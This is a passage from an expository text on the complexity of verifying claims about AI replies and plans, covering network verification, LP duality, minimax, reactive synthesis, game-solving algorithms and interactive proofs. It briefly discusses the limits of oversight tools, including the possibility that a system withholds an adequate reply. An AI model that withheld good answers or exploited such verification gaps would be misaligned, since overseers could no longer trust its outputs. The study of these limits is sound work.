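*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows how the time limit alone can change a question's complexity class. It studies a network that receives its own output as its next input, much as a controller acts repeatedly on a machine. The question is whether some starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden region within T steps. This is NP-complete if T is written as a row of T marks and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, where a short number can specify a very long run. With no time limit, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every case correctly. Four neurons per layer are enough for all three results.

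The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine and stores the tape in the digits of a number. Most numbers in the starting region do not encode a tape, so one output permanently flags any run that reads an invalid digit.

If the claim "this program never does harm" is false, a critic can show this with finite evidence by running the program until the harm occurs, but no algorithm can calculate in advance how long that might take. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) similarly proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether some input makes a state space model, an alternative to the Transformer, behave in a given way. These questions are decidable in principle for real computers, which have finite memory, but *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that checking a fixed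 finite system can still be PSPACE-hard.

### Do these classes apply to real approvals?

People may judge replies by knowledge and intuition that no known fast program reproduces, so a human judge may not be a polynomial-time checker. One can instead treat the judge as an oracle and define the levels relative to it. The claim that every request has a reply the judge accepts is then a Π₂ claim relative to that oracle. Marro and Lombardi similarly prove that attacking a classifier is in Σₙ₊₁ if classifying an input is in Σₙ. The earlier proof that some flaws in ∀∃ claims lack short witnesses also works with the oracle, provided that NP differs from coNP for machines that can consult it.

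This answer requires a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same case, and people do not always do so. Quantifiers also make rare mistakes matter. If a judge wrongly accepts one bad reply in a million, a random sample will probably miss the mistake, but the claim "there is a reply the judge accepts" may be true only because of that mistake.

Another objection is that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with input size, while an approver has one system of fixed size. For example, Szeider found that OpenAI's algorithm for satisfiability is just exhaustive search at any practical size.

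Fixing the network does not by itself remove the difficulty, because the question about it can still vary. Bournez and colleagues constructed a single network that can simulate any Turing machine on any input, with the machine and the input encoded in the starting point. This requires starting points with unlimited precision.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether hard cases are so contrived that a small change would make them easy, by adding random noise to every weight. The proof encodes a formula with m clauses as a network whose maximum output is above or below the safety threshold by a margin proportional to m. The total effect of the noise grows more slowly than m, so the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). So no exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time on every network with such noise,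 unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

We therefore cannot use the complexity classes to predict how long a particular network will take to verify, but they do show a tradeoff for general tools. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that complete verifiers need exponential search in the worst case, while polynomial-time ones leave some questions undecided. Most practical tools are for feed-forward networks, and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes Transformers as "largely out of reach".

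The test R also needs a definition of "adequate", and nobody has fully defined a safe and useful reply. Until the parties agree on a test, a claim about adequate replies has no definite class, and a company can dismiss any counterexample by changing the definition. Writing the test down can reveal that the claim is trivial or has a hidden quantifier. If a polite refusal counts as adequate, every request has an adequate reply. If a reply is safe only when nobody could use it to cause harm, the test contains "for every use", and the claim rises to Π₃.

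Wurm gives an example from privacy. The strict requirement is that changing the secret part of an input never changes the output. Checking this is coNP-complete, but trained networks tend to violate it by margins too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, and checking Wurm's version of this requirement is one level higher. Checking a simple limit on how far the output may move would stay in coNP.

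### Changing the question

An approver who cannot settle a claim can often replace it with an easier one. Instead of showing that every request has a safe and useful reply, a company can fix a system and claim that its replies always pass, which is a coNP claim. Or it can test each reply before releasing it, which only requires running R. The AI then supplies the reply, so the approver need not know in advance whether one exists. Similarly, the claim that a plan costs less than ten million is easier to check than the claim that no cheaper plan exists.

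Testing replies one by one gives no assurance in advance that the system will produce an adequate one. If it does not, there may be no adequate reply, or the system may have failed to find one or withheld it. A reply can also pass the test and still leave no adequate reply for the next turn, and a test that looks ahead must again quantify over later messages and replies. If a fallback such as ending the conversation is always acceptable, this problem does not arise.

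The AI cannot establish a "for every" claim by supplying one good response, but it may be able to supply a proof. (In debate, a second AI system supplies the objections.) *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that no fixed verifier that accepts only true claims can certify every compliant system, however complex, and recommends that each system come with its own proof. This spares the approver the search for a proof, if one short enough to check exists, but the limit remains because a fixed proof checker is also a verifier of this kind.

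## Duality and convexity: when optimality has a short proof

The claim that no better plan exists covers every alternative plan, and in general a true claim of this kind may have no short proof. But in one large family of planning problems it always has one. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each tonne of one product and 2 for each tonne of another, and has to decide how many tonnes, x and y, to make of each:

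maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 9, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Making 3 tonnes of the first product and 1 of the second respects every limit and earns 11. There are infinitely many other plans, but doubling the first limit and adding the third shows that none of them earns more:

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 · 4 + 3 = 11.

The multipliers 2, 0 and 1 on the three limits are therefore a witness for a claim about every plan. (They also have a practical meaning. Raising the first limit from 4 to 4.5 would add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the best earnings. Raising the second would add nothing, because the best plan uses only 6 of the 9 units it allows.)

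### Linear programs and their duals

A *linear program* maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. In matrix notation, it maximises cx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x now stands for the whole list of variables. The *dual* program finds the multipliers u, one for each limit, that prove the lowest upper bound on cx. It minimises ub subject to uA ≥ c and u ≥ 0.

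By *weak duality*, every such u gives a bound on every allowed x. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022), von Stengel derives this in one line:

cx ≤ uAx ≤ ub.

The first step holds because uA ≥ c and x has no negative entries, and the second because Ax ≤ b and u has no negative entries. *Strong duality* adds that if both programs have allowed solutions, some x and u satisfy cx = ub, so multipliers can always prove that the best plan is optimal. If the input numbers are fractions, some optimal x and u have only polynomially many digits, because they solve linear equations taken from the constraints.

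*Farkas's lemma* provides a similar witness when a set of linear limits cannot all be met. The system Ax ≤ b has no solution if and only if there is a u ≥ 0 with uA = 0 and ub < 0. Multiplying each limit by its entry in u and adding the results gives the contradiction 0 ≤ ub < 0. For example, if the workshop's owner insists on earning at least 12, the new limit is −3x − 2y ≤ −12. Adding it to the third limit and twice the first gives 0 ≤ −1.

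The lemma depends on *convexity*. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a given A, the lists b that some x can satisfy form a convex set, and a flat surface separates this set from any b outside it. The multipliers u are the coefficients in that surface's equation.

Strong duality follows from the lemma:

1. Let M be the maximum of cx, and let v be any larger number. Then no x satisfies Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0 and cx ≥ v together.
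2. By Farkas's lemma, there are multipliers u ≥ 0 for the limits and t ≥ 0 for the demand cx ≥ v such that uA ≥ tc and ub < tv.
3. If t were 0, u would prove that no x meets the original limits, but some x does. So t is positive.
4. Dividing u by t gives multipliers that prove a bound below v. Since v can be as close to M as we like, the lowest bound that multipliers can prove is M.

### Rotas with simple rules

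Suppose the hospital's only rules are that nurses must be qualified for their shifts and that each takes at most one. By *Hall's theorem*, in the form given in *Sharp lower bounds for bisections of graphs with bounded maximum degree* (2026), a rota covering every shift exists exactly when, for every set S of shifts, at least |S| nurses are each qualified for some shift in S. Otherwise, the minimum number of uncovered shifts is the largest shortfall in any set.

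*Hall's marriage theorem* (2025) derives the theorem from an equivalent one by König. A nurse and a shift form a pair if the nurse could work that shift. By König's theorem, the largest number of shifts the nurses can cover equals the length of the shortest list of nurses and shifts that includes a member of every pair. If the nurses cannot cover all the shifts, this list has fewer entries than there are shifts, so it contains fewer nurses than there are shifts missing from it. Every nurse who could work one of the missing shifts must be on the list, so those shifts have too few qualified nurses.

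A critic can now refute the manager's claim about ten absences by sending the ten names and, say, three shifts for which only two qualified nurses remain, so the flaw again has a witness. The critic can even leave out the names, because a set S of shifts is vulnerable exactly when fewer than |S| + 10 nurses could work at least one of them. If the ten absences all fall among those nurses, too few remain to cover S.

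The manager can also prove a true claim without listing 2.2 × 10¹⁶ rotas, by giving one rota per shift. Each is drawn from the full staff, covers every shift, and puts eleven nurses on the shift in question. If that shift belongs to S, the rota assigns |S| + 10 different nurses to S, so S is not vulnerable. By Hall's theorem, these rotas exist whenever the claim is true. A computer can find them in polynomial time, so with these simple rules the manager's ∀∃ problem is in P.

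Clashes between shifts remove this guarantee, because a rota with clashes can encode the colouring of a map. Some other rules are easier to handle. Smet, Brucker and colleagues, in *Polynomially solvable formulations for a class of nurse rostering problems*, reduce a large class of rostering problems to finding a minimum-cost flow through a network, which can be done in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Nurse Scheduling Problems*, a Utrecht master's thesis, determines for most combinations of a set of common rules whether the problem is NP-complete or solvable in polynomial time.

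### The minimax theorem

Duality can also remove a quantifier from an ∃∀ claim. Suppose one player picks a row of this table while another picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number where the row and column cross.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 4 |

The row player can guarantee only −1 with a fixed row, and the column player may have to pay 3 with a fixed column. Both can do better by choosing at random. If the row player picks row 1 with probability 0.6 and row 2 with probability 0.4, the average payment is 0.6 · 3 − 0.4 · 2 = 1 against column 1 and −0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 4 = 1 against column 2. If the column player picks each column half the time, the average payment is 1 against either row. The row player can therefore guarantee an average of 1 and no more.

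The claim "the row player can guarantee an average of v" has the form ∃∀: there is a mix of rows such that, for every column, the average is at least v. If the claim is false, every mix of rows has some column that keeps the average below v. By the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, a single mix of columns then keeps the average below v against every row, so a critic can refute the claim with that one mix instead of a separate column for each mix of rows. In the example, the even mix of columns refutes the claim that the row player can guarantee 1.01. The theorem follows from strong duality, because finding the best mix of rows is a linear program and finding the best mix of columns is its dual.

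Checking a mix this way requires a table small enough to go through. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues report in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* that finding the exact value of the game is EXPTIME-complete when a circuit computes the entries. An approximate value is easier to find. Suppose the manager picks a rota at random before an opponent picks ten absent nurses, and wants to maximize the probability that the rota works. A general result in Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* implies that the manager can come within 0.1 of the best probability by choosing with equal probability from a list of fewer than 1,900 rotas.

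Their proof draws k rotas at random from the best mix. For any one set of absences, the share of the drawn rotas that work falls short of its expected value by 0.1 or more with probability at most e^(−0.02k). With k just under 1,900, this is less than one in 2.2 × 10¹⁶, the number of possible sets. The probability of such a shortfall for at least one set is therefore less than 1, so some list of k rotas avoids it for every set.

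Testing a proposed list against every set of absences is still a coNP task, but two lawyers can settle the dispute as in an S₂ problem. One submits a list of rotas and the other a list of absence sets, and the judge tests every rota against every set. If the true value is far enough from the threshold, one lawyer has a list that wins whatever the other submits. Fortnow and colleagues prove that the approximation problem is complete for the version of S₂ that allows inputs to be guaranteed to meet a condition like this one.

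But mixing rotas changes the claim. A mix that works with probability 0.9 against any ten absences need not contain a rota that works for every set of ten absences, and the claim that such a rota exists still has both quantifiers.

### Witnesses on both sides

The question "can the workshop earn at least v?" has a short witness for either answer: a plan for yes, or a list of multipliers for no. Problems with this property form the class NP∩coNP. The class includes the earlier question about divisors of 91 and the problem of deciding who wins a parity or mean-payoff game, two kinds of infinite game used in the automatic design of controllers.

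Knowing that a problem is in NP∩coNP does not by itself provide a fast way to find the witnesses. Von Neumann explained duality to George Dantzig in October 1947, but the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming came only in 1979. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP∩coNP is in P.

No NP-complete problem is in NP∩coNP unless NP equals coNP, by the earlier argument about map colouring, so we should expect duality to fail for NP-complete problems.

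### Whole numbers and hollow sets

It still works in some cases. In the earlier example with three nurses, five shifts formed a ring in which neighbours clashed, and a sixth clashed with all five. Give each shift in the ring a weight of ½ and the sixth a weight of 1. A nurse can work at most two shifts in the ring, or the sixth alone, so each nurse can cover a total weight of at most 1. The weights add up to 3.5, so three nurses are not enough.

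The Grötzsch graph, a pattern of eleven shifts and twenty clashes, needs four nurses, although the best weights add up to only 2.9. Weights cannot prove a higher lower bound because any bound they prove also holds for fractional rotas, in which half a nurse can work one group of shifts and half another, and 2.9 nurses are enough for such a rota. The difference between the fractional and whole-number answers is called an *integrality gap*.

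The gap can be large. Suppose a museum has 100 rooms with a corridor between every two, and every corridor needs a guard in at least one of the rooms it joins. The museum needs 99 guards, because a corridor between two empty rooms would be unwatched. But half a guard in each room, 50 in total, satisfies the linear limits, so multipliers cannot prove that the museum needs more than 50.

Extra limits can close the gap in this museum, but probably not in every museum. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a September 2026 proof, found by an internal OpenAI model, that approximating the smallest number of guards within any fixed factor below two is NP-hard on general networks. If every network had a short proof of a lower bound that close to its true minimum, NP would equal coNP.

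Requiring variables to be whole numbers is one source of non-convexity. For example, the condition x² = x allows only 0 and 1, and no flat surface can have both of them on one side and ½ on the other. In a non-convex problem, a search can also stop at a plan that isn't the best. When maximising x² between −1 and 2, every small step away from −1 lowers the value, but the value at x = 2 is four times as large. In a convex problem, a plan that no small step improves is the best overall.

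### Certificates that are too long

Algebra can still supply proofs for some non-convex problems. The equation x² − 2x + 3 = (x − 1)² + 2 proves that the left side is never below 2, since a square cannot be negative. More generally, a *sum-of-squares certificate* that r(x) ≥ θ, under the conditions pᵢ(x) = 0 and qⱼ(x) ≥ 0, is an identity

r − θ = (a sum of squares) + Σⱼ (a sum of squares) · qⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ,

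where the λᵢ are any polynomials. For every allowed x, the last sum is zero and the rest cannot be negative.

If one limits the degree of the polynomials, the search for a certificate becomes a *semidefinite program*, a convex generalisation of a linear program. Many papers concluded that polynomial time was enough to find one. Ryan O'Donnell pointed out in 2017 that the certificate may be too long to write down. Raghavendra and Weitz (2017), in *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs*, explain the difficulty with a chain of conditions:

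y₁² = y₂, y₂² = y₃, …, yₙ₋₁² = yₙ, yₙ² = 0.

The last condition makes yₙ zero, the one before it then makes yₙ₋₁ zero, and so on down to y₁, so y₁ ≤ ¼ is true. A sum-of-squares certificate for this bound exists, but it is very long. At the point y₁ = ½, y₂ = ¼, y₃ = 1/16 and so on, all the conditions hold except the last, which fails by only 2^(−2ⁿ), while ¼ − y₁ is −¼. The squares cannot make the right side of the identity negative, so λ, the multiplier of yₙ², must be at most −¼ · 2^(2ⁿ) at this point. For n = 100, writing out the coefficients of λ takes around 10³⁰ binary digits.

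O'Donnell, whose full example had short certificates of degree four, asked whether requiring every variable to be 0 or 1 would prevent the problem. Raghavendra and Weitz proved that it would not. They replaced each yᵢ with a sum of 0/1 variables minus a constant, and showed that the coefficients stay enormous unless the degree reaches about the square root of the number of variables.

They also proved that short certificates suffice for many standard problems, including finding large groups of mutual friends. Their condition requires the constraints to have a solution, so it does not cover proofs that no solution exists. *On the Bit Size of Sum-of-Squares Proofs for Symmetric Formulations* (2025) shows that symmetric systems with certificates of a fixed degree also have short ones.

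*Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) notes that, for semidefinite programs in general, both yes and no answers have witnesses if a checker can handle real numbers exactly, but that nobody knows whether the problem is in NP∩coNP in the ordinary model of computation.

### Quantifiers over real numbers

Some ∀∃ claims range over real numbers from the start. The *Hausdorff distance* between two shapes is at most d if, for every point of either shape, there is a point of the other within distance d. Jungeblut, Kleist and Miltzow proved in *The Complexity of the Hausdorff Distance* (2023) that, for shapes defined by polynomial conditions, deciding whether this distance is at most d is complete for a class of ∀∃ sentences about real numbers.

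A real number that makes such a sentence true need not have a short description. The conditions x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², and so on to x₁₀₀ = x₉₉² force x₁₀₀ to have about 6 × 10²⁹ binary digits, and other conditions have only irrational solutions. Even a purely existential claim about real numbers may therefore lack a short witness. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to such claims. It lies between NP and PSPACE, and *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) still described its exact complexity as wide open.

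*∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) proves that ∃ℝ lies in the *counting hierarchy*. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. The first level of the hierarchy, PP, contains the problems whose answer is yes exactly when more than half of all candidate strings pass a checker's test. Each further level adds an oracle for the level below, and the whole hierarchy lies in PSPACE. The proof puts ∃ℝ on the fourth level and sentences with w alternating blocks of real quantifiers on level 9w + 17, so real ∀∃ and ∃∀ sentences are on level 35 or below. A similar OpenAI proof, released on 6 October, also covers any fixed number of blocks but gives a weaker bound for ∃ℝ, level 26.

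The proof handles exponentially large solutions by counting, without writing them down, so it does not supply short witnesses. It also leaves open whether adding a real quantifier makes a problem harder. According to *Completeness for the Complexity Class ∀∃ℝ and Area-Universality* (2017), ∃ℝ and ∀∃ℝ are about as likely to differ as NP and Π₂. If the number of quantifier blocks grows with the input, the bound 9w + 17 grows too, and the theorem no longer places the problem at any fixed level.

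## Reactive synthesis and counter-strategies

A *reactive system* is a program that keeps reading inputs and setting outputs and is never meant to finish, such as a lift controller or a hospital alarm system. A claim that some system can always respond adequately has a "for every" and a "there is" at each of infinitely many steps. Even so, as in linear programming, a finite witness exists whether the claim is true or false, but it may be far too large to check.

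### Realizability

Engineers often write specifications for these systems in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. For example, a specification might say "always, if someone presses the button, the light eventually comes on". A specification is *realizable* if some system, meaning a policy that chooses each output from the inputs so far, meets it whatever the environment does. *Reactive synthesis* is the task of deciding whether a specification is realizable and, if it is, building such a system automatically.

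Suppose a specification requires the light to be on at each step if and only if the environment presses the button at the next step. For every infinite sequence of presses, some sequence of light settings satisfies this requirement, namely the presses shifted one step earlier. But the system has to set the light before it receives the next input, so the environment can win by pressing the button if the light was off and leaving it alone if the light was on.

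This rule is a *counter-strategy*, a policy for the environment that defeats every system. It needs one bit of memory and refutes the claim of realizability without a search through all systems. A fixed list of presses would not refute the claim, because some system would happen to guess the list correctly.

### Either a system or a counter-strategy

A counter-strategy is a single policy for choosing inputs that makes every system violate the specification. An unrealizable specification does not obviously have one, because unrealizability only means that each system fails on some inputs, and those inputs might differ from system to system.

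A game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy. Hex is determined because it ends after finitely many moves, so one can work backward from the final positions to find out who wins. The axiom of choice implies that in some infinite games neither player has a winning strategy. Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that games are always determined when the specification is written in a certain logic that includes LTL. Either some system meets the specification or the environment has a counter-strategy, and the winner can always use a finite-state machine.

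*Model checking* can verify either machine. It decides whether every infinite run of a finite machine satisfies a formula, in time linear in the number of states and exponential in the length of the formula. If a proposed system fails, the model checker returns a run that violates the specification. The run is a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats for ever, so it has a finite description.

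However, the machines can be enormous. Suppose a system receives a stream of n-bit codes, then a signal, then one more code, and must say whether the last code appeared before the signal. An LTL formula can express this by comparing codes bit by bit, and its length grows roughly as n². The system must remember which codes it has received, because any two different sets of codes require different answers for some last code. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets. With n = 20, the machine needs at least 2^1,048,576 states. A program can store the set in 128 kilobytes of memory, but no model checker could go through the states one by one.

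Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding whether an LTL specification is realizable is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems that deterministic machines solve in time 2^(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p. Since 2EXPTIME provably contains problems outside EXPTIME, and EXPTIME contains NP, no polynomial-time checker can confirm every realizable specification from a witness of polynomial length. The same holds for unrealizable specifications, because 2EXPTIME is closed under complement. Unlike the corresponding statements about ∀∃ claims and Hex positions, these results do not depend on unproved assumptions.

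### Specifications that tools can handle

Engineers often use a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced in 2006. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Both may include rules about the initial state, rules about any two successive steps, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The system must keep its guarantees as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions.

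Since each rule looks at most one step ahead, a tool can build the game directly from the specification. If the inputs and outputs can take N combinations of values, the number of operations needed to solve the game grows roughly as N², where a single operation can process a whole set of combinations. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion combinations, so the number of operations is still exponential in the number of variables, but no longer doubly exponential. Researchers have used GR(1) to generate an arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus. The arbiter is a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use the shared connection.

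First drafts of specifications are often unrealizable, usually because the engineer has left out an assumption. Suppose a pedestrian crossing must eventually show green after every request, but never while an ambulance is near. A simple counter-strategy for the environment is to press the button once and keep an ambulance near forever.

In 2011, Li, Dworkin and Seshia proposed using counter-strategies to find the missing assumptions. Their method computes a counter-strategy, looks for a simple assumption that rules it out, adds the assumption and tries again. For the crossing, it might add "again and again, there is no ambulance near". The specification then becomes realizable, because the crossing can wait for such a moment and turn green.

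The assumption "nobody ever presses the button" would also rule out the counter-strategy, and a crossing that never turns green would then meet the specification. Someone who knows the junction therefore has to approve each assumption. Other tools let the engineer play the system's part against the counter-strategy, which can reveal which requirement causes the problem.

### Parity games

For full LTL, the standard method turns the specification into a game on a graph. It first builds an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs at each step and moves between states, each labelled with a whole number. A run satisfies the specification exactly when the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. For "every request eventually gets an answer", two states are enough, "request pending" (labelled 1) and "nothing pending" (labelled 2). The run returns to 2 infinitely often if every request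 gets an answer, and otherwise it eventually stays at 1.

The environment and the system then take turns choosing inputs and outputs, and their choices move a token around the automaton. This is a *parity game*. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes it as a game in which Alice and Bob walk along the arrows of a graph with no dead ends, and Alice wins if the largest number seen infinitely often is even. The system plays Alice's role here.

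The automaton must be deterministic, because the system has to act without knowing what will happen later. A nondeterministic automaton, which can guess future inputs, needs up to about 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n. A deterministic one has to track which of those states are still possible, which adds a second exponential to the number of states.

The winner of a parity game doesn't need to remember the play so far. The winner has a winning strategy that makes the same move every time the play reaches a given position, so it can be written as a list with one move for each position the winner controls. In synthesis, the automaton's state supplies all the memory the winner needs, so a finite machine can carry out the strategy.

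To check such a list, one deletes the winner's other arrows, so that only the loser has choices. The loser can then win only by reaching a loop whose largest number has the wrong parity, and a search of the graph finds any such loop in polynomial time. Whoever wins has such a list, so deciding the winner is in NP∩coNP. This is consistent with Pnueli and Rosner's result, because the list is short only relative to the graph, which may be doubly exponential in the length of the specification.

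For decades, nobody knew how to find these lists quickly. In 2017, Calude, Jain and three colleagues published an algorithm that takes about n^(log d) steps, multiplied by a fixed power of n, on a graph with n places and d different numbers. In earlier bounds, the exponent grew in proportion to d or √n. The new bound is *quasipolynomial*, meaning the exponent grows no faster than a power of log n. The algorithm also applies to model checking for the μ-calculus, a logic for describing program behavior, because that problem is equivalent to solving parity games.

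The worst case for LTL remained doubly exponential. The graph can have about 2^(2ⁿ) places and 2ⁿ different labels, so even a method that takes (number of places)^(number of labels) steps needs only about 2^(2^(2n)) steps, which is doubly exponential. No faster method can get below the doubly exponential lower bound.

### Games with costs

Sometimes a controller must also keep a quantity low, such as its average energy use. In a *mean-payoff game*, two players move a token forever along the arrows of a graph, and each arrow has a weight. Min tries to minimize the long-run average weight, and Max tries to maximize it. Each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the token's current position. When both use such strategies, the token ends up repeating a single loop, and the outcome is the average weight of that loop.

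One can translate a parity game into a mean-payoff game by replacing each number p with the weight (−n)^p, where n is the number of places in the graph. On any loop that visits no place twice, the weight for the largest number is greater in magnitude than the weights for all the smaller numbers combined, so the average weight is positive if the largest number is even and negative if it is odd.

Memoryless strategies work because a finite opening does not affect the long-run average. *Lasso Games* (2026) studies a version that stops when the token first returns to a place it has visited, and averages all the weights up to that point. Deciding whether a player can keep this average at 0 or above is PSPACE-complete. The opening now affects the average, and the players must consider where the token has already been, as in Geography.

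*Strategy iteration*, a common way to solve mean-payoff games, starts with any strategy for one player, works out the opponent's best reply, changes a choice that can be improved, and repeats until no change helps. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, note that it works very well in practice although it takes exponential time in the worst case. They prove that a variant runs in polynomial expected time on any graph with a little random noise added to its costs. By contrast, Soltanalian showed that noise does not make exact verification of neural networks easy.

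### The algorithms of 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, the best worst-case bound for mean-payoff games came from a randomised form of strategy iteration. As Zwick (2026) describes in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, the algorithm removes a random arrow that the current strategy does not use and solves the smaller game. If the removed arrow would not improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal for the whole game. Otherwise the algorithm switches to that arrow and starts again from the improved strategy.

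If one player controls n places with two arrows each, the expected number of improvements is at most e^(2√n). For n = 100, this is about 5 × 10⁸, while the player has about 10³⁰ strategies. But e^(2√n) grows faster than any quasipolynomial bound, and the method behind the 2017 algorithm helped little with mean-payoff games.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which Fortnow described the next day in *Open No More* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games among them. Soleymani and Farina (2026) independently reached a similar result with a more general method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*.

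Their algorithm also solves *simple stochastic games*, in which some places belong to Max, some to Min and some to chance, and Max tries to reach a target. The value of a place is the probability that Max gets there under best play. At Max's places it equals the highest value among the next places, at Min's the lowest, and at chance's the average. One can start with any guess and apply these rules over and over, but this may take exponentially many rounds. (The calculation uses a slightly discounted version of the game, which guarantees that only one list of values satisfies all the rules.)

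Soleymani and Farina instead treat the list of values as a point in a cube with one dimension for each place. In each round, the algorithm cuts an eighth off one side in every dimension without cutting off the true point. About five rounds halve the cube's width.

The difficult part is deciding which side to cut. The algorithm divides the dimensions into two groups, solves a smaller problem for each while holding the other fixed, and uses the answers to judge which sides are close to the true point. A single judgment is reliable only for sides that are extremely close, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over many judgments. For d places, the total time is 2^((log d)³), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

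This bound was soon improved. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported on 28 November that there is now a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. Such an algorithm also solves mean-payoff and parity games in polynomial time, by the reductions that Soleymani and Farina describe.

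### Knowing the values without a strategy

In a shortest-path problem, anyone who knows the distance from every place to the destination can easily find a route by following, from each place, an arrow whose length equals the drop in the remaining distance. Knowing the correct value of every place in a mean-payoff game does not give the strategies as easily.

In a mean-payoff game, knowing the value of every place may not be enough to determine which move a player should make. Suppose Min moves from place A and Max from place B, and each can leave the token where it is for a payoff of 0 or send it to the other place for a payoff of −1. If Max always stays at B, the average payoff is never below 0. If Max always moves to A, Min can send the token back every time and bring the average down to −1. Both places have value 0, so Max cannot tell from the values alone that it has to stay.

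*Biases* are numbers that record the gains and losses along the way, which the values leave out because they do not affect the long-run average. In the example, A can have bias 0 and B bias 1. At B, Max adds the cost of each arrow to the bias at its end, which gives 0 + 1 = 1 for staying and −1 + 0 = −1 for moving. Values and biases together form a certificate that a checker can test arrow by arrow, and optimal strategies for both players can be read from it.

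Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, proved that without the biases, finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. They start from any unsolved game and build another one whose values are known in advance:

1. Halfway along every arrow, let Max jump to any place for a huge penalty. One jump does not change the long-run average, so every place now has the same value μ, the highest in the original game. Nobody needs to know what μ is.
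2. Make a copy in which the players exchange roles and every cost changes sign. Every place in the copy has value −μ.
3. Let the players make moves in the two games alternately. Every place in the combined game has value 0.
4. Give the combined game to a method that finds strategies from values, and tell it that all the values are 0. By deleting arrows one at a time and testing the strategies that come back, one can work out optimal strategies for the original game.

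The values in the last step are correct, but they would be 0 whatever the original game was, so a fast method for turning values into strategies would solve every mean-payoff game.

An optimal strategy for one player may not help to find one for the other. Suppose every position in a game has value 0, and each of Min's positions has an exit to a loop of weight 0 that play never leaves. Always taking the exit is then optimal for Min, but knowing this doesn't help Max decide what to do if Min stays. Max's best reply to the exit strategy is easy to compute, but it may do badly against other strategies. Dorfman and Zwick show that finding an optimal strategy for Max remains as hard as solving the game.

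If the source will also answer questions about other games, one can use it to find an optimal strategy for Max. One can delete an arrow leaving one of Max's places, ask whether the values have changed, and put the arrow back if they have. Repeating this until only one arrow leaves each of Max's places gives an optimal strategy. This method doesn't work with a source that answers only once. The strategy-stealing argument for Hex is similarly limited, since it shows who wins the original game without providing a winning move.

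Dorfman and Zwick's theorem ignores polynomial factors, so now that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, the theorem no longer suggests that recovering a strategy is slow. Anyone who has the graph can compute the strategies directly, but the graph for an LTL specification may be doubly exponential in the specification's length. When a tool reports that a specification is unrealizable, an engineer must trust the tool or repeat its work unless it also supplies a small counter-strategy, which the engineer can check and use to find the missing assumption.

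## Interactive proofs for PSPACE and the work of the honest prover

An engineer who doubts a tool's report that a specification is unrealizable has one more option, which is to question the tool.

In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* exchanges messages with a *prover* about a claim and then accepts or rejects it. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, use two conditions:

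- *Completeness:* if the claim is true, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, no prover makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

Repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote makes both kinds of error as rare as one likes. IP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have interactive proofs.

Suppose two social networks of 1,000 anonymous members look alike, and the prover claims that they differ, meaning that every possible matching of their members fails to make the friendships coincide. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its members, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover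 is right half the time, and its chance of being right in twenty rounds out of twenty is less than one in a million.

If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question and send the whole conversation at once. That conversation would be a witness, so only problems in NP would have such proofs.

### The sum-check protocol

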